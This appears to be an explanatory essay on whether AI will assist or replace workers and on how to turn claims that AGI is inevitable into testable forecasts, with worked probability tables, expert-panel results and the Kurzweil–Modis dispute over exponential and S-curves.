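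Radiology is a well-known case of AI assisting workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Nine years later, Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. One rich hospital may not represent the profession, and its number of patients may have grown too. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Narayanan expects AI to take over only part of the work in many other jobs too. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says AI will take every task that people can specify precisely, and people will keep the work in between, such as deciding what needs doing next.

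Drago replies to Barnett and colleagues that automation will create a market for tools that counter it, because people whose jobs are at risk will want to stay competitive. These people far outnumber the companies buying automation, and more customers bring more feedback and more production, which lowers costs. Solar panel prices fell this way, by about 20% each time the world's total production doubled. At that rate, a tool that costs $100 today would cost about $11 after ten doublings. Drago's company is working on one such tool, an AI that learns from a single person's data and acts only for that person.

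But automation can also get cheaper through practice, and companies can pay more for it than worried employees can. Drago sees part of this problem. If too many people lose their jobs before the tools are good enough, they won't be able to afford them, and the market he is counting on will disappear. He doesn't guarantee that his approach will work, and he calls both futures extremely speculative.

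Whether AI assists workers or replaces them depends partly on law. A record of how an experienced claims assessor works could train an assistant that belongs to the assessor or a replacement that belongs to the insurer, and ownership rules affect which one gets built. Governments could also change the mix of data that companies collect. Farboodi and colleagues find that companies left to themselves generally collect the wrong mix for society as a whole, because each ignores how its data affect everyone else's future productivity.

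Government loans changed how electricity spread in the United States. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten city homes had electricity but only about one in ten farms did, because private utilities saw little profit in long rural lines. In 1935 the federal government set up an agency that lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build the lines themselves, and by the early 1950s most farms had power.

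## How to turn a claim of inevitability into a forecast

Nobody can refute the claim that AI will transform the world eventually, because there is always more time for it to happen. A forecast is easier to test because it specifies an event, a deadline and a probability, such as a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Turning a claim of inevitability into a forecast takes only a little arithmetic, and it makes unstated assumptions explicit.

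### Small chances over many years

Suppose that developers have a 3% chance of building AGI in any given year if nobody has built it already. (The 3% and the other inputs here are illustrations, not estimates.) The chance that nobody has built it after n years is 0.97^n, so the chance that somebody has is 1 − 0.97^n. The second chance passes 50% after 23 years and 95% after about 100.

The table compares this with two variants. The first adds a 1% chance each year of a lasting barrier, such as a worldwide ban that never fails or a catastrophe that ends AI research for good. The second has no barrier, but the 3% shrinks by a twentieth every year, as it might if the remaining ideas kept getting harder to find.

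| Years from now | 3% every year | 3%, plus a 1% chance of a lasting barrier | 3% at first, then shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 25% | 22% |
| 23 | 50% | 46% | 34% |
| 50 | 78% | 65% | 43% |
| 100 | 95% | 74% | 45% |
| No time limit | 100% | 75% | 45% |

On its own, a constant 3% chance each year would make AGI nearly certain in the long run, even though it is very unlikely next year. But a constant chance makes almost any event nearly certain in the long run, including a lasting barrier to AGI, so the forecast depends on which comes first. AGI is three times as likely as the barrier in each year, so it comes first in three cases out of four, and its total probability never exceeds 75%.

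The barrier has this effect only if it is permanent. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and developers then resumed work, the total would again approach 100%, though the average wait for AGI would double from 33 to 67 years. This is roughly what Bostrom's completion conjecture implies about bans.

In the last column, the yearly chances add up to only 60%, however long people wait. The overall chance approaches 100% only if the yearly chances add up without limit. Someone who says "eventually" therefore has to show that the yearly chances don't fade too quickly and that nothing stops the work for good. Accelerating invention would be evidence only for the first.

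### Four premises at 90% each

The argument from accumulation works only if all four of its premises are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66%. That is well short of inevitability, even though each premise seems convincing. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, someone would have to be nearly 99% sure of each premise.

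The 66% understates the probability of AGI, because AGI could arrive even if the argument fails, for example through slow work without any explosion. If AGI had an even chance of arriving when the argument fails, its total probability would be 83%. The number of steps is also partly a matter of taste. A critic who split each premise in two and gave each half 90% would get 43% without finding any new reason for doubt.

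### What forecasters were asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a panel answered two linked questions in April and May. The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The second was what year this would happen, if it happens. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

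The 2050 date assumes that the milestone arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply that the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, rather than 50%, though multiplying two medians is only approximate. The implied chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. A forecaster who gave AGI only a 10% chance this century could also have answered 2050 to the second question.

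Under the institute's demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The forecast is also about what panellists will say, and they could disagree for years about a system that already meets the definition.

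A forum post, *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, describes a related mistake involving an earlier question to the same panel. The question asked what share of panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", but the answers were reported as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster certain that 40% of panellists would choose "rapid" would answer 40%, even if they saw no chance of a majority choosing it. The panel's organisers corrected the wording but maintained that their main findings stood.

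The panel's experts also gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact on society will be at least comparable to that of agriculture. Their answers to the AGI question imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many of the experts seem to think AI could transform the world before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

Other forecasts concern different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the automation of programming. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the result of an earlier survey that anyone could join.

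| Forecasters | Event | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, researchers | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, volunteers | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo's own forecast | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Mid-2028 |

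The wording of a question can move the answer by decades, so a single date deserves little trust. The first two rows are almost 70 years apart, although a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", but that hardly explains such a large gap. Even on tasks alone, researchers who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

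Recent experience suggests moving the slower forecasts earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The institute's panel also answered before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Still, accuracy over 18 months is only weak evidence about a forecast for 2050.

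Even close observers revise their forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch. Kokotajlo's date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI was improving faster than he had expected. He also reduced the length of the tasks AI must be able to complete to meet his threshold, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

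Some popular forecasts can't be scored. In October the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The report grades its own predictions each year, and counted two of last year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. To grade this one next autumn, Benaich will have to decide what he meant by AGI. The headline of Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, is that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". It gives no probability, so it could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

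### Why the same evidence leads to different forecasts

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they have different views of history, not because they know different technical facts. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider such change inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it only likely. Weak "skeptics" accept that long-range forecasting is possible but expect slower growth or use different models. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

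Three questions divide the camps:

- Can people build intelligence that isn't biological, and would they recognise it?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovations overcome bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear, at about the same rate, or more slowly?

Fisher and Severini's claim that science can't settle any of these seems too strong. Anyone can check whether a machine does a job well. The returns to AI research, which bear directly on the question about bottlenecks, can be measured in principle, though the estimates are still too uncertain to answer it.

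They place a heavy burden of proof on the transformationalists, who have to defend a favourable answer to all three questions, and have to be completely certain of each if they call the outcome inevitable. That burden is fair for anyone who claims certainty. But someone who gives AGI a 2% chance this century also needs reasons, and declining to forecast isn't the same as giving a low probability.

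Expert surveys have the same problem. Bostrom used them in 2014 in place of Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents already shared those men's assumptions. Only 31% of the people approached replied, and about 68% of those who did came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run.

### One history, two curves

The longest-running dispute about how to extrapolate from history is between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster. Modis thinks the growth that Kurzweil sees as exponential is the first half of an S-curve, which rises ever faster until about halfway and then levels off, like the number of bacteria in a dish as the food runs out.

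The early part of an S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. Suppose something starts at 1 and doubles three times, reaching 8. In the same time, it would reach 7.9 on an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and 7.5 on one with a ceiling of 100. A small measurement error would hide the difference. After four more doublings, the exponential would reach 128, while the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 would reach only 56.

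Kurzweil and Modis used the same data, a list of 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis treated all of them as equally important and assumed that a milestone adds more complexity the sooner the next one follows. Modis (2024) reports in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that an S-curve and an exponential curve fitted the results about equally well, except at the most recent point, which the exponential overestimated. But the exponential put the next five milestones between 2009 and 2021, while the S-curve put the next one in 2033. When 2021 had passed without a milestone he considered comparable, Modis concluded in favor of the S-curve.

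Modis then changed his list of milestones. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. That is ten years before the date the S-curve predicted and 14 years after the date the exponential predicted. He fitted a new curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, derived from 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT suggested and he checked. The new curve also fits the past closely, and it puts the next milestone in about 2050.

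Modis's forecast of internet use is a simpler test, because a percentage has a ceiling. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, argued that the boom years were over and that significant growth outside the United States and Europe was a couple of decades away. According to Fisher and Severini, he expected use to level off at around 72%. For ten years this looked accurate for the United States, where FRED's *Internet users for the United States* shows between 69% and 75% of people online from 2006 to 2015. The figure then jumped 11 points to 86% in 2016, which may partly reflect a change in how the data were collected, and reached 95% in 2024. The forecast for other countries failed sooner. In China, the share of people online rose from under 10% in 2005 to about half in 2015.

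Modis had called the 72% notional, and one failure doesn't show that Kurzweil's curve is right. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis differ only about when the S-curves level off. He also doubts that growth can literally become infinite. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred a curve whose growth rate rises exponentially, which stays finite at every date. The American historian Henry Adams was less cautious. In 1909, starting from the doubling of coal output, he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

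A forecaster can guard against such mistakes by giving weight to several curves. If one curve implies AGI by 2040 and an equally plausible one implies no AGI this century, a sensible forecast puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at about 50%, however well either curve fits the past.

### Whether believing in AGI brings it closer

A forecast about AGI, unlike one about the weather, can affect what it predicts, because it can change what companies and governments do. This is why Fisher and Severini worry that believing AGI is inevitable encourages the race to build it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, told the Carnegie Council that people wrongly treat AI like the weather, as something they can only prepare for.

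Some evidence suggests that expecting a technology can hasten its arrival. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, cites a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. The study describes a lock-in, in which governments invest because they expect AI to come, and then need it to come so that the investment pays off. But the documents can't show how much governments would have spent if they had believed something else. The false belief about Germany that hastened the American atomic bomb is better evidence.

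Belief alone isn't enough, though. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly for fear that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute says the programme failed even by its own standards. It had money but lacked the methods and computing power it needed.

Where belief does speed up AI development, the forecast may still be accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of AGI is 3% if most developers believe it is coming and 1% if most don't. Over 50 years, that gives a 78% chance in the first case and 39% in the second. A forecaster today should use the number for the world we live in, including its beliefs, and can't dismiss the 78% just because belief helped to produce it. But the 78% doesn't mean that AGI is unstoppable, since the chance would be half as large if most developers didn't believe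 AGI was coming.

Believing that AGI is coming can also delay it. The AI company employees who signed a request for tools to coordinate a slowdown in development did so because they took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. If their efforts succeed, AGI will arrive later than in the forecasts that alarmed them.
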